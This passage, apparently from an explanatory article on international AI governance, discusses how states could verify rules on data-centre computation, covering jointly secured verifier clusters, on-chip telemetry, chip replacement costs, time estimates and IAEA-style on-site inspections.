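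The verifier also needs somewhere to analyse confidential data. For re-running work, Baker and colleagues propose a small cluster that both sides help to secure. The verifier would supply and run the chips, and the operator would control what information leaves the building. The cluster can be small because it repeats only a sample of the work, but nobody has built one that two rival states would trust.

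Protection inside the chips, including the secure telemetry that Rahman and Tajdari's method requires, would probably take longest. If existing chips turned out to be insecure, they might have to be replaced. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion, and many more AI chips are now in use.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. The five-year estimate assumes specialized verification hardware in data centres and a jointly verified facility for confidential analysis, and it allows for training spread over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of under two years for the signature check is shorter partly because inspectors would do more of the work.

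Admitting inspectors would save time on hardware, but it requires a political decision, which technology can't replace. Inspectors would have to witness recordings of approved work, check the meters for tampering and find out what caused an alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest following the IAEA's practice of having inspectors read monitoring equipment on site, with the operator's staff present, so detailed readings never have to leave the building. If a state refused even this, other countries could still use satellites, informants and intelligence agencies to look for large data centres, but they would have little chance of learning from power draw what the chips inside were doing.
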